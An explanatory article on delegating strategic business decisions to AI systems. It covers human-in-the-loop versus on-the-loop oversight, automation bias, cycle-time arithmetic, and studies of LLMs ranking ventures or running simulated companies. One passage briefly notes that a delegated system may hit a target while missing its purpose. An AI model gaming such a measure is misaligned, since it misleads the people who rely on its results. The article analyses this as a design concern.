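# Delegating strategic judgement to AI: faster decisions and human-on-the-loop oversight in organisations

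## Strategic decisions and the ways to share them with a machine

Organisations have begun to give AI systems parts of decisions that their most senior people used to make, such as which strategy to pursue, which company to buy and which molecule to develop into a drug. Many of the newer systems are built on a large language model (LLM), an AI model that learns from text and can read documents, answer questions and write analyses. An agent is a system, usually with an LLM at its core, that carries out a series of actions with software tools, such as searching a database, filling in a spreadsheet and then emailing the result. Delegating here means giving a system the task of analysing, recommending, choosing or acting while a person or a body, such as a board of directors, keeps the responsibility. Organisations delegate partly for speed, but whoever keeps the responsibility then has to supervise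 work they no longer do.

### Four stages of a decision

Suppose a pump manufacturer is deciding whether to buy a smaller rival. Somebody has to collect the rival's accounts, customer contracts, patents and court records. Somebody has to work out from these what the rival is worth, how many of its customers would leave after a sale, and how far the two product ranges overlap. This investigation of a company's finances, contracts and risks is usually called due diligence. The board then chooses among its options, which include bidding at one price or another, building a new factory, and doing nothing. If it decides to buy, somebody has to send the offer, sign the contract, pay, and merge the two firms.

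*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing and acting. The paper is about automation in general, and its division is useful because a designer can automate each stage separately and to a different degree. The pump maker could leave the gathering and the valuation to software and give it no part in the choice. Alternatively, the directors could vote to build up a stake in the rival and have a trading program buy the shares. A reader therefore learns very little from the statement that a company "uses AI for acquisitions" unless it also specifies the stage.

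The stages overlap, though. A system that reads 4,000 contracts and reports the forty that look risky has in effect decided that the board will not see the other 3,960. The European Union's data protection supervisor, the EDPS, argues more generally in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that software that only recommends has already judged which data are relevant and drawn inferences from them, so its output reflects earlier decisions that the user never sees. A board that delegates analysis but keeps the final choice therefore has somewhat less control over the decision than it may think.

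### What makes a decision strategic

*How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) reports that strategy scholars define strategic decisions as commitments of resources and courses of action that shape long-term performance, such as entering a new market. It lists five features that make such decisions unusually hard, and the purchase of the rival has all of them.

The decision to buy a rival is complex, and its parts depend on one another. The right price depends on whether the customers stay, which depends on whether the rival's sales staff stay, which depends on how the buyer plans to merge the firms. The stakes are high, since a bad purchase can cripple the buyer. The commitment runs over several periods, and the company can only partly undo it. It can resell the rival, but perhaps at a loss and without the engineers who have since left. Feedback is late and very noisy. If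 profits are down after three years, the directors may be unable to tell whether the purchase or a recession is to blame. The uncertainty is also deep, meaning that no clear precedent or rule covers the case.

A delivery company, by comparison, decides how to route a parcel thousands of times a day. It soon learns whether the parcel arrived, a mistake makes one delivery late, and it can choose another route the next day. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, Dan Leiva, founder of the advisory firm CXAmplify, gives parcel routing as an example of a cut-and-dried process in which an agent can decide by specific rules.

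Strategic decisions lack the properties that make routing easy to delegate. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introductory essay to a 2026 special issue of *Strategy Science*, proposes four conditions that govern how fast organisations will hand over discretion. First, people must be able to score the decisions credibly and repeatedly. Second, guardrails, budgets or a way to reverse decisions must limit the damage from errors. Third, the organisation must be able to define a good result without creating a target that the system can hit while missing the purpose. Fourth, it must be able to assign responsibility and audit what the system did. Parcel routing meets the first three fairly easily. Buying the rival fails the first almost completely, because the score arrives years later and the company buys this rival only once. On this view, AI will enter strategy where people can measure its performance,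 which need not be where it reasons best. The essay compares this with algorithmic trading, where decision rights moved to machines rather quickly once a verified metric showed that the machines did better.

There is no sharp line between routine and strategic decisions. A program that adjusts prices in response to competitors makes small, reversible decisions whose results can be measured quickly, and each one is routine. According to the essay, such decisions become strategic when together they determine how the firm competes. A company can therefore delegate part of its strategy without deciding to do so.

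Allen and McDonald also explain why the question is fairly new. Earlier AI systems learned from well-structured, repeatable data, which strategic decisions rarely provide. LLMs can work from the contracts, memos and market reports that executives read, so it is at least plausible to give them such work, though this doesn't show that they do it well.

### Who does what: the loop terms

Four terms describe how the company and the system can share the purchase decision. The arrangements differ in what a person has to do before the decision takes effect.

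With a human in command, people decide whether to use the system and for what, and they take every binding decision themselves. The pump maker's directors have the system read the contracts and estimate a value. They then debate the purchase, settle the price and instruct their lawyers. The system's output has no effect unless a person uses it.

With a human in the loop, the system runs the process, but a person must approve or amend each output before it takes effect. In an acquisition, for example, the system proposes a shortlist of targets, then a price, then the text of an offer. After each proposal, the process stops until the head of acquisitions approves or changes it.

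With a human on the loop, the system acts within set limits while a person monitors it and can intervene, without approving each act. The system's mandate is its written goals, limits and permissions. Here the mandate might allow it to negotiate with the rival's advisers up to a price of €80 million, and require it to pass the case to the head of acquisitions if the rival discloses a lawsuit. Passing a case up on such a condition is called escalation. Otherwise, the system makes offers and counter-offers while the head of acquisitions watches, and she can halt the talks.

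With the human out of the loop, the system negotiates and completes the purchase, and nobody can intervene before the money is spent.

A single purchase can combine several of these arrangements. The company might let software sort the files unsupervised, put a lawyer on the loop for the contract review, require sign-off on the valuation and leave the bid entirely to the board. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) acknowledges in a footnote that human intervention in every decision cycle is in many cases neither possible nor desirable. Such intervention is plainly possible for the bid, but may not be for each of several thousand contract clauses.

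Organisations use these terms differently enough to mislead. In the Commission's footnote, being on the loop includes intervening while engineers are still designing the system and monitoring it afterwards. Being in command means overseeing the system's whole activity, including its social and legal effects, and having the power to decide when and how to use it. According to an account carried by Mondaq, Sagar Shah, an associate partner at the consultancy McKinsey, told a London conference in September 2026 that a human in command must approve any binding action before the agent takes it, while a human in the loop works alongside the agent and can redirect it. At Cognizant, an IT services company, "human in the loop" means that approval is required, its chief AI officer Babak Hodjat told TechTarget. When a company says it keeps a human in the loop, it is therefore worth asking what would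 happen if that person did nothing.

The terms also describe formal rights, which people may not exercise. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, began to use a tool that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but according to the EDPS they frequently followed the tool's recommendation. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation, or to miss what the system did not flag. The EDPS argues that a process is in effect automated when a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, and that an organisation whose staff rely heavily on recommendations should treat the system as if it ran by itself. By that standard, a head of acquisitions who approves every proposal without reading it is only formally in the loop.

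### Where the terms come from

The loop was originally a control loop, a repeated cycle of reading a machine's state, deciding on a correction and applying it. Researchers on supervisory control study people who plan the work of automated machinery, monitor it and step in when something goes wrong, instead of operating it by hand. They ranked automation on scales of up to ten levels, from those where a person takes an active part in each decision to those where the person is out of the loop. These scales mostly record who has the authority to make the final decision. Parasuraman and colleagues refined them by applying the levels to each of the four stages separately, so that one system could rank high on analysis and low on choice.

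The division into in, on and out of the loop became prominent in the debate over autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) defined a human-in-the-loop weapon as a robot that can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon does both under the oversight of an operator who can override it, and a human-out-of-the-loop weapon does both with no human input. The US Department of Defense used its own terms in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. Human Rights Watch (2013) matched the on-the-loop weapon to the directive's "human-supervised autonomous weapon system". According to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the department's policy, although a serving four-star general had described keeping a human in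 the decision as a line within current policy.

One detail of the military history also applies to companies: supervision does not make a system less autonomous in the official sense. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the definition in the 2023 revision of the directive, which expressly counts weapons that an operator can override as autonomous. Likewise, a negotiating agent is still autonomous when a head of acquisitions watches it and can stop it.

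Militaries and companies also have different reasons for accepting human-on-the-loop oversight. An earlier version of the directive allowed human-supervised weapons to select and engage targets, though not human ones, in local defence against time-critical or saturation attacks, where missiles come too fast, or too many at once, for an operator to approve each shot. The exception for missile defence persists in a bill that members of both parties introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, which would otherwise require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses of AI-enabled weapons, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). A company buying a rival has weeks and can wait a few days for an approval. Its case for moving a person from in the loop to on the loop therefore has to rest on the time and cost that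 approvals add, and one can roughly calculate the time.

### How much time a faster stage saves

Cycle time is the time from the start of a decision process to a result that somebody can act on. Suppose a share *p* of it goes on work that a system does *s* times faster, and the rest takes as long as before. The new duration, as a fraction of the old, is

(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*.

The first term is the work that the system does not touch, and the second is the accelerated work. Suppose the pump maker's process takes twenty weeks, ten for reading and analysis and ten for negotiation, meetings and regulators. If the system makes the reading and analysis ten times faster, then *p* = 0.5 and *s* = 10, and the new duration is 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the old one. The cycle falls from twenty weeks to eleven, a 45% reduction. Even if the system did the reading and analysis instantly, the other ten weeks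 would remain, so speeding up that half cannot save more than 50%. Computer engineers know this relation as Amdahl's law.

| Share of the cycle that speeds up | Saving if twice as fast | Saving if ten times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 12.5% | 22.5% | 25% |
| 50% | 25% | 45% | 50% |
| 80% | 40% | 72% | 80% |

After the first large gain, increasing *p* saves much more time than making the model faster. Going from ten times to a hundred times as fast would save the pump maker only about six more days. Without knowing *p*, readers can therefore tell almost nothing about the speed of the whole decision from a claim that a tool works "ten times faster".

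The formula depends on assumptions that can fail in real projects. In it, *p* is a share of elapsed time, but a task can take up most of the staff's hours and little of the calendar. The formula also assumes that the steps happen one after another. If the lawyers' review runs in parallel with a slower regulatory filing, speeding up the review may not bring the result forward. Finally, the formula leaves out any new work. If people need two weeks to check what the system produced, the eleven weeks become thirteen and the saving drops to 35%.

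Using AI does not shorten the time spent waiting for human approvals. Suppose a twenty-week process includes three weeks of waiting for someone to sign off intermediate results, and AI speeds up the other work enough to cut the total to eleven weeks. With a human in the loop, the three weeks of waiting remain, and their share of the process rises from 15% to more than a quarter. With a human on the loop, the waiting is removed and the process takes eight weeks. As the system gets faster, the approvals become more noticeable and the pressure to drop them grows, whether or not they were catching mistakes.

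By late 2026 companies had gone much further in using AI for analysis than in giving it authority to act. *Can AI Do Strategy?* describes informational support, in which a system scans markets, summarises and drafts as a junior analyst would, as already widespread. It places mergers and acquisitions in the highest of its four tiers of delegation, which it likens to a chief executive's role and where slow feedback and unsettled liability still hinder delegation. Companies more often plan to use agents that act than already use them. Deloitte's 2026 survey, as TechTarget reports it, found that 74% of companies plan to deploy agents within two years, while 21% of respondents said they had a mature model for governing them. The 74% covers agents for any purpose, most of which presumably have nothing to do with strategy. Cognizant is moving some internal processes from sign-off to supervision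 as its trust in the agents grows. Shah expected that over the following six to twelve months a person would still approve consequential actions or take part in decisions that need judgement in most live use, and that more of the repeatable work could move to supervision over 24 to 36 months. That is one consultant's forecast, and he limited the shift to repeatable work, which does not include decisions such as buying a rival.

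## Strategic planning: generating, forecasting and ranking options

A strategic plan sets out the large commitments a company intends to make over the next few years. Suppose the pump manufacturer draws one up every year, and buying its rival is one of several proposals competing for the same money. Its planners scan the market, generate options, forecast the results of each, compare them and write a paper for the board. An LLM can contribute at every step. How much time it saves depends on what was causing the delay at that step. Researchers have also produced some fairly surprising evidence on whether it improves the plan.

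### The planning cycle, step by step

In the scan, the model summarises what has changed, using trade reports, competitors' accounts, customer complaints and the sales staff's notes. It can also fill in a standard framework. Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, had GPT-4 analyse the business-school industry with Porter's Five Forces, a checklist of the pressures that rivals, new entrants, substitutes, suppliers and buyers put on profits. They judged the answer about as broad and deep as an MBA student's. But the model can't summarise information that nobody has recorded. If the pump maker wants to know whether its customers would pay more for a quieter pump, it has to ask them and wait for the replies.

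To generate options, planners give the model the scan along with the company's goals and limits, and the model returns a list of possible moves with a short case for each. Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim asked GPT-4 for three events that could make business schools obsolete, and then for a plan to thrive in one of those futures. It also produced 15 objections when they asked it to attack the plan of a school that wanted to use a billion-dollar gift to reposition itself around technology and entrepreneurship. The researchers assessed these demonstrations themselves, so the exercise shows little more than that the output is plausible. The company also may not be able to carry out every option, so someone has to check, for example by finding out whether a rival's owners would sell or getting a builder's quote for a new factory.

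*Can AI Do Strategy?* sorts strategic questions into four levels by how much evidence there is to forecast from. At the first level, the pump maker might ask how many pumps it will sell next year if present trends continue. At the second, it might ask how a bigger advertising budget would affect sales, which is harder because it involves cause and effect, though the firm has changed the budget before. At the third, it might ask what would happen if it stopped selling pumps and charged a monthly fee for pumping, as firms in other industries have done with their own products. At the fourth, it might look for a business that nobody has tried, for which the relevant data do not exist yet. At each level, the model receives the option and whatever evidence there is, and produces an estimate with reasons.

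The monthly-fee question depends on analogies, and people and models seem to make opposite mistakes with them. *Can AI Do Strategy?* summarises an experiment by Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam in which people often overlooked a valid analogy to a business problem but rarely misapplied one. The LLMs rarely missed a valid analogy but often offered spurious ones that sounded coherent. Somebody at the pump maker therefore has to remove the spurious analogies from the model's list. If no analogy is close enough, the company has to run a trial with real customers, which will take a season if demand for pumps is seasonal.

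To compare the options, the model ranks them from a description of each and gives its reasons. People first have to specify what counts as better, for example whether steady income matters more than growth, and two divisional heads who disagree may need several meetings to settle this. The model then turns the ranking and the figures into a draft board paper, perhaps with a list of questions directors are likely to ask. The finance department still has to check the figures, and the directors have to read the paper. If the board meets once a quarter, having the paper ready three weeks early doesn't lead to an earlier decision unless someone calls an extra meeting.

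Having more material does not necessarily improve a decision either. *Can AI Do Strategy?* also reports an experiment by Kanis and colleagues in which people analysed strategic problems, some with an LLM and some under time pressure. The people with an LLM considered more factors but in less depth, and their predictions did not improve.

### Agreement with expert judges

Most early studies of how well models rank options compared the models' rankings with expert opinions, which are much easier to get than outcomes. Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim ran two such studies with GPT-3.5, which was already old when they published.

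One study tested how well an AI model could generate strategies. The researchers took ten business plans from applications to a European startup accelerator, five accepted and five rejected. They gave the model only the founder's description of the problem and had it write the rest, including the solution, the market and the sales strategy. They removed language errors from the founders' versions, then showed the plans to 250 people with investment experience without saying who had written them. The evaluators scored the model's plans 0.14 standard deviations higher on average and were five percentage points more likely to recommend accepting them. Practically all of the difference in scores came from the rejected applications, while for the accepted ones the model's plans scored about the same as the founders'.

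The other study tested evaluation by having the model score 138 plans from a startup competition on the same ten criteria as the competition's judges, who were venture capitalists and angel investors. The model's scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the judges' averages, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. They agreed with those averages better than individual judges agreed with one another, though this comparison somewhat overstates the model's performance because averaging removes much of the noise from both sets of scores.

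When each plan is scored out of 100, the scorer may drift, and two middling plans may get the same mark for different reasons. Pairwise comparison replaces the scores with many small choices. Suppose the pump maker has four options: buy the rival, build a factory, sell pumping for a monthly fee, or do nothing. The model reads descriptions of two options and picks the better one, then chooses again with the same two in the opposite order. Four options make six pairs and therefore twelve choices, and each option takes part in six of them. The option with the most wins comes first. In general, *n* options require *n*(*n* − 1) choices.

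Reversing the order of each pair matters because models tend to favour a position on the page. If a model picks whichever option is listed first, each option wins once and the bias cancels out. Ranking thirty options this way requires 870 choices. At five minutes each, one person would need more than seventy hours, which is presumably one reason boards do not use this method.

*Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions* (Doshi, Bell and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to two sets of 60 business models, one generated by an AI and the other submitted by entrants in a competition. The researchers paired business models from the same industry and gave the pairs to LLMs from five developers. They varied the wording of the request and the role the LLM was told to take, such as founder, investor or industry expert.

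Single choices were unreliable because they often depended on the order of the options. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Promise and Pitfalls of AI in Strategic Decision-Making*, the most consistent combination of model and prompt in the first set, GPT-4 Turbo with a request to reason step by step, picked the same business model in both orders 80.9% of the time. GPT-3.5 did so 29.9% of the time in the second set, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. In about seven pairs out of ten, GPT-3.5 chose the same position twice, whichever business model was there. A manager who asks a chatbot once which of two plans is better may well get an answer that depends on the order in which the plans were listed.

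Doshi and colleagues got different results when they pooled the choices from all AI models, roles and prompts. In both sets, each business model's share of wins then had a correlation of about 0.67 with its share among human experts. Adding more judgements helped more than making them more varied. Even so, the top business model in the pooled ranking matched the experts' top choice in only five of ten industries in the first set and four of ten in the second. Agreement on the best option is the more relevant measure for a company that will pursue only one.

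None of this shows that the rankings were right, because experts can be wrong and a model trained on their writing may repeat their mistakes. The rankings can only be checked against later outcomes.

### A tournament with real outcomes

If a model is tested on past ventures, its training data may include how they ended. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, avoided this problem by using outcomes that did not exist yet. Forecasters predicted which of 30 American technology projects would raise the most money on Kickstarter, a website where the public pledges money towards products that inventors want to make. The projects were still raising money, and all had started after the developers finished collecting the models' training data. The researchers lodged the predictions in a public archive before the results were in.

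The LLMs, managers and investors all worked from the same project summaries of about 500 words, which covered the product, the team and the risks but left out names and the money raised so far. Nineteen LLMs each made all 870 pairwise comparisons, writing a short analysis before each choice. The 346 managers, recruited online, judged three pairs each, and the researchers combined their choices into a single ranking. Three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects from printed sheets, on camera and without software.

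The main measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which expresses how closely a predicted order matches the real one. For each project, take the difference *d* between its predicted and its actual rank, square it, and add up the squares. Then

*ρ* = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

A perfect prediction gives 1, an exactly reversed one gives −1, and guessing gives about 0. Suppose the pump maker's four options turn out to rank A, B, C, D, and the forecast was B, A, C, D. Two options are one place out, so the squared differences in rank add up to 2 and *ρ* = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Swapping the two worst options, C and D, would also give 0.8, even though a company that can fund only one option cares about the top of the list.

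| Forecaster | Rank correlation with money raised | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top five's money captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| 346 managers, combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | under 50% |
| Guessing | 0 | 50% | 19% |

OpenAI's GPT-5 models, apart from the smallest, came close behind Gemini at 0.67 to 0.71. With 30 projects, a correlation below about 0.31 could easily be due to chance, so the managers' combined ranking and the weakest investor's could be guesses. The gap between Gemini and the managers is very unlikely to be luck (*p* = 0.001). The gap between Gemini and the best investor is less secure, because its *p*-value of 0.063 passes the paper's 90% test but would fail the more usual 95% one. Elsewhere, the paper puts the best investor's accuracy at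 roughly 60%, which *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* (Smelser, 2026) repeats as three in five. The detailed results give 67%, which makes Gemini's lead somewhat smaller.

The last column of the table shows the money raised by each forecaster's five favourite projects as a share of the money raised by the five most successful projects. On this measure the managers did as well as many of the models and far better than the investors. Two projects, a finger-worn controller for computers and a modular vacuum cleaner, raised 78% of the top five's total, so any forecaster with both among their five favourites scored well, however badly they ordered the rest. Acquisitions teams and venture funds depend on such outliers, and for them the tournament gives much weaker grounds for preferring the model to a crowd of managers.

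Each of the 346 managers saw only six of the 30 projects, so their overall ranking combines the views of hundreds of people with different standards. Its poor result therefore does not show how well a manager would do after studying all 30. The managers' task also differed slightly from the models'. The models were told to act as expert crowdfunding analysts, while the managers were only asked which project would raise the most from customers and donors. The managers could probably work out the setting, since the summaries had a heading about crowdfunding.

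### Adding more judges, human or artificial

Teams of forecasters generally did not beat the best single one, although pooling had helped in the work of Doshi and colleagues. Combining Gemini's ranking with the best investor's lowered the correlation from 0.74 to 0.67. A combination of the three best models got about 0.69, and larger groups did worse. One pair, Gemini with GPT-5 Mini, reached 0.77, but the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

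The two sets of results are easier to reconcile than they look. Doshi and colleagues started from single choices, many of them little better than a coin toss, and pooling averaged out the noise. In the tournament each model's ranking already pooled 58 choices about every project. What remained were errors that the model made consistently, and more of the same does not remove those. If *n* forecasts have errors that correlate at *r*, they carry only as much information as

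*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. Ten runs with *r* = 0.9 are worth about 1.1. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde ran four of the cheaper models ten times each and found no improvement on average.

The researchers identified Gemini as the best model from the outcomes, but a company has to choose its model before it knows them. In a second tournament, with 26 new projects and no human forecasters, Gemini scored 0.63 and GPT-5 on its high-effort setting scored 0.69. The models' rankings in the two tournaments correlated at only 0.54. General reputation was also a poor guide, as Anthropic's Claude models came near the bottom of the LLMs despite strong results on most common tests. A company that does not know which model suits its problem may still be safer using an average of several good ones, even if that average would have scored below the best model.

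Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde warn of an "augmentation trap", in which a firm makes a better forecaster's results worse by adding a human check. Csaszar told Smelser, "If you include a human in the mix, performance decreases." But the mix in the experiment was an average of two finished rankings. Nobody read the model's reasoning and overruled it because of something the summary had left out, which would normally be a head of acquisitions' job. The experiment is a good reason for a company not to average its directors' hunches with the model's ranking. It is weak evidence about cases where a director knows something relevant that the summary left out, such as that the rival's chief engineer is about to resign.

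### Crowdfunding totals as a stand-in for strategy

Kickstarter suits researchers because the result is public, arrives within weeks, and is beyond the forecaster's influence. Corporate strategy mostly lacks these properties. If the pump maker buys its rival, the outcome will depend on how well it merges the two sales forces, how competitors respond, and events several years away. The paper lists all of these as things its tournament leaves out. A model can also correctly predict that backers will give a project a great deal of money, even if they are wrong to do so because the project never delivers a product.

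A ranking also doesn't show whether the top option is worth doing. If the pump maker has four bad options, pairwise comparison will still put one of them first, so the list should include "do nothing".

The mix of projects is a further limitation. By the paper's own categories, 17 of the 30 were apps, websites or other software, and none of these raised more than $15,600. The eight most successful projects were all physical products. A forecaster who ranked every physical product above every software project, without ordering the projects within either group, would have had a rank correlation of about 0.63. That rule benefits from hindsight, but it still gives about 0.58 when applied unchanged to the 26 projects of the second tournament, where the best model reached 0.69. The models did beat the rule, and it is unclear whether they used anything like it. Still, a good part of their lead over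 the managers could come from one broad fact about what the public pays for on such sites, and few boards face a choice that depends so heavily on a single fact of that kind.

The results probably apply best to early screening, where a company has many proposals in a standard format and has to decide which deserve a closer look. As examples, the authors suggest corporate teams that sort acquisition targets and committees that choose among research projects. It is much less certain that the results apply to the final decision on one large purchase.

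### The objection that prediction looks backwards

Some strategy scholars would see limited value even in a perfect ranking. In *Theory Is All You Need*, Felin and Holweg (2024) argue that an LLM learns statistical associations from existing text, so its output is largely backward-looking and imitative. People, in their account, begin with a theory of how something could work, which the available data may not support, and then act to produce new data. They call this gap between evidence and conviction a data-belief asymmetry, and their main example is heavier-than-air flight. Before the first aeroplanes, no powered heavier-than-air machine had carried a person in sustained, controlled flight, so a forecaster relying on that record would have advised against funding one.

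They support the contrast by comparing how machines and children learn language. They estimate that recent models were trained on about 13 trillion tokens (roughly, words), while a child hears perhaps 36.5 million words in its first five years. This is good evidence that the two learn differently but weaker evidence about strategy, because two very different ways of learning can both produce good forecasts.

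The tournament counts against the objection if the objection means that a system trained on the past cannot judge new things. None of the projects existed when the models were trained, yet the best models ranked them well. A new project can follow old patterns. New gadgets on Kickstarter presumably sold much as earlier ones had, so a forecaster who knows the pattern doesn't need a theory of each product.

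The objection might instead mean that such a system cannot originate the theory on which a new business rests. The tournament did not test this, because the thirty founders had already decided what problem to solve and how, and the models only judged the results. The accelerator study comes closer, because GPT-3.5 wrote whole strategies, but the founders had supplied the problem. The strategies were also judged by whether investors approved of them, and investors might well reject an idea as novel as the aeroplane once was. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde accept that their setting may require little theory-building, and claim only that their evidence supports the models as evaluators of existing options. *Can AI Do Strategy?* summarises a panel discussion in which Felin restated his position that strategy requires forward-looking causal reasoning and that AI only recombines correlations from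 the past.

A fair test would be to find ventures that succeeded although most informed people had thought them hopeless, and check whether models had rated them any higher. It would need a large sample, because most ventures that look hopeless do fail. Until someone runs that test, Felin and Holweg's argument supports having people frame the problem, but it is a poor reason to stop a model from ranking the options. The pump maker's planners may be the ones who think of charging for pumping instead of selling pumps, and a model can then compare that idea with the factory.

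Software may also help with the framing. *Can AI Do Strategy?* describes Aristotle, a system of cooperating agents that Camuffo and colleagues designed to help people build and test a theory of their business. According to Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, Camuffo and colleagues found that the design of such a system affects whether users examine its output critically or passively let it think for them.

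### How much faster planning gets

The experiments above measured agreement or accuracy, and none of them timed a planning cycle. Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim remark that a model can produce almost instantly an analysis that might take a junior employee days, but they offer this as an illustration. Kanis and colleagues varied how much time people had, which tested the effect of time pressure rather than measuring time saved. The available figures on how long planning takes in real companies come from firms with products or services to sell.

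The consultancy McKinsey has described an "executive AI" that collects a chief executive's documents, emails and meeting notes and infers how that person weighs options and risks, so that staff can prepare proposals accordingly. According to Asianet Newsable, McKinsey's example is a company whose chief executive had attended 1,800 meetings in a year, nearly 500 of which ended without a decision. Within a few months of the system's introduction, 30% more decisions were ready for approval when staff first presented them, and far fewer matters went up to the chief executive.

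This at least addresses a real source of delay, since a proposal sent back for more work may wait weeks for the next meeting. The size of the saving is unclear because the account doesn't include the original first-attempt approval rate. If 40 proposals in 100 used to pass at the first attempt, a 30% increase would bring that to 52, so twelve in 100 would avoid a second round. With a month until the next meeting, the average saving would be about four days per proposal. The account also omits planning times before and after the system was introduced, and any comparison with a similar company that didn't use it. Staff may have prepared better because the chief executive was paying attention to how they prepared. A proposal written to match the chief executive's known preferences will also pass more easily, whether or not it is good. McKinsey itself lists reduced diversity of opinion among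 the risks.

Arist, an American startup, makes a bolder claim. Its agents decide which employees to interview, ask follow-up questions, and compare the answers with internal records to diagnose an organisation's problems. According to the Hindi news outlet Aaj Tak, Arist says it can complete such a diagnosis in 72 hours, where a consultancy might need months. Software could plausibly save weeks by interviewing hundreds of people at once. But the 72-hour figure is the vendor's own and covers only the diagnosis. The company still has to generate options, compare them and get a decision. By the cycle-time formula, if the diagnosis used to take a quarter of the whole process, making it instant would cut the total time by at most 25%. The claim also comes without evidence that the diagnosis is correct. Arist's chief executive, Michael Ioffe, estimates that human consultants misdiagnose the problem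 in about 90% of cases, but he gives no comparable error rate for his agents.

An independent study would have to record when planning began and when the board could act, in companies with and without such a system, and count the hours people spent checking the output. Neither McKinsey's case nor Arist's claim, as reported, includes this data.

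## Systems that run a company over many decisions

Running a company differs from the tournament's one-off ranking of ventures because each decision changes the options for the next. If the pump maker buys its rival this year, it has less cash for the factory next year. It also has to make several more decisions before it knows how the purchase turned out. If it runs out of cash in the meantime, it can't benefit from a plan that would have paid off in year five.

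Small risks also add up. Suppose a system has a 1% chance each month of making a mistake that ruins the company. The company's chance of surviving *n* months is 0.99ⁿ, which is 89% after one year but only 27% after eleven. For the company to have an 80% chance of lasting eleven years, the monthly risk would have to be below 0.17%. The calculation treats the months as independent, which they are not, because a system can correct an early mistake it notices, or may act every month on a false belief it started with.

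Companies rarely let anyone experiment with their whole strategy, so most of the evidence comes from simulations, in which a model makes the decisions for a fictional company and a program calculates the results. Researchers call such a simulation a benchmark when they use it as a standard test to compare models.

### A battery maker with an old and a new technology

Allen and McDonald used Back Bay Battery, a simulation that business schools use to teach strategy. The player manages a battery company for eight years. At first, an established type of battery brings in about 80% of revenue, and supercapacitors, a newer technology with few customers, bring in the rest. Each year the player sets prices, forecasts sales and divides a research budget between the two.

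The research budget can't exceed 3% of the revenue the player forecasts. An optimistic forecast allows a larger research budget, but if sales in any year fall 50% short of the forecast, the player loses the job and the run ends. Three loss-making years in a row also end the run. Around year four, foreign competition cuts sales of the established battery almost regardless of what the player does. Supercapacitors need several years of steady research before they sell well, so a player who waits for the downturn to invest is too late, but investing too heavily too soon eliminates the profits that pay for the research.

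The models' training data probably included material about the exercise. When Allen and McDonald asked six of the models how to win Back Bay Battery, four gave detailed answers that matched public teaching material. The researchers therefore renamed the company EnergyCo, invented new names for its technologies and customers, and rewrote the briefing. None of the six models could give useful advice on winning at EnergyCo.

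They then tested 34 models and compared their results with the first attempts of 249 MBA students. Early models such as GPT-3.5 did much worse than the students. Several models from late 2024 and early 2025 beat the student average, led by OpenAI's o3-mini, a fairly small model. The trend then reversed. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, all from the second half of 2025, scored below the student average, although newer models were still improving on science and chat benchmarks.

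Part of the reason was that the newer models favoured the existing business. They tended to make good profits but earn very little from supercapacitors. In one run GPT-5 decided to "Pause all QSC R&D due to long lead times" (QSC was the disguised name for the supercapacitor). Some of these models were also dismissed early, which reduced their total revenue. With dismissal switched off, GPT-5 and o3 still earned high profits and neglected the new technology.

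How bad this is depends on the scoring. The score averages total profit, total revenue, and supercapacitor revenue in the final year, each scaled so that the worst run gets 0 and the best gets 1. A run with the highest profit and the lowest figures on the other two would score 0.33, while a run 60% of the way from worst to best on all three would score 0.6. Across the LLMs' runs, the two revenue measures had a correlation of 0.76, so the score comes close to counting growth twice. An owner who mainly wanted profit over the eight years would think better of GPT-5 than its ranking suggests.

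The standard instructions also gave the models no goal and only asked for decisions for the coming year. To find out whether GPT-5 had assumed that profit was the aim, Allen and McDonald repeated the test with instructions that stressed the new technology. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did only slightly better, so a misunderstanding about the goal can't be the whole explanation. o3-mini, the top model in the ranking, did much worse because it spent so much on the new technology that losses ended its runs early. Since a change of instructions can affect the top model this much, the ranking is a poor guide to which model a company should buy.

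The student average is also fairly easy to beat. The students played once, outside class, for an hour or two, though their course had covered this kind of technological change. Their average total profit was $62.1 million with a standard error of $5.1 million, which implies a standard deviation of about $80 million across the 249 students. That spread is wide enough that many of them probably lost money.

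### Five hundred days at a software company

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) sets agents a longer task with an explicit measure of success. The agent runs NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software subscriptions, for 500 days. It starts with $1 million and no customers, and its score is the cash it holds on the last day. If cash falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run ends. The agent can use 34 tools to set prices, buy advertising, fund research and negotiate with business clients. It can also search a database of 19 tables and write its own programs to analyse the data.

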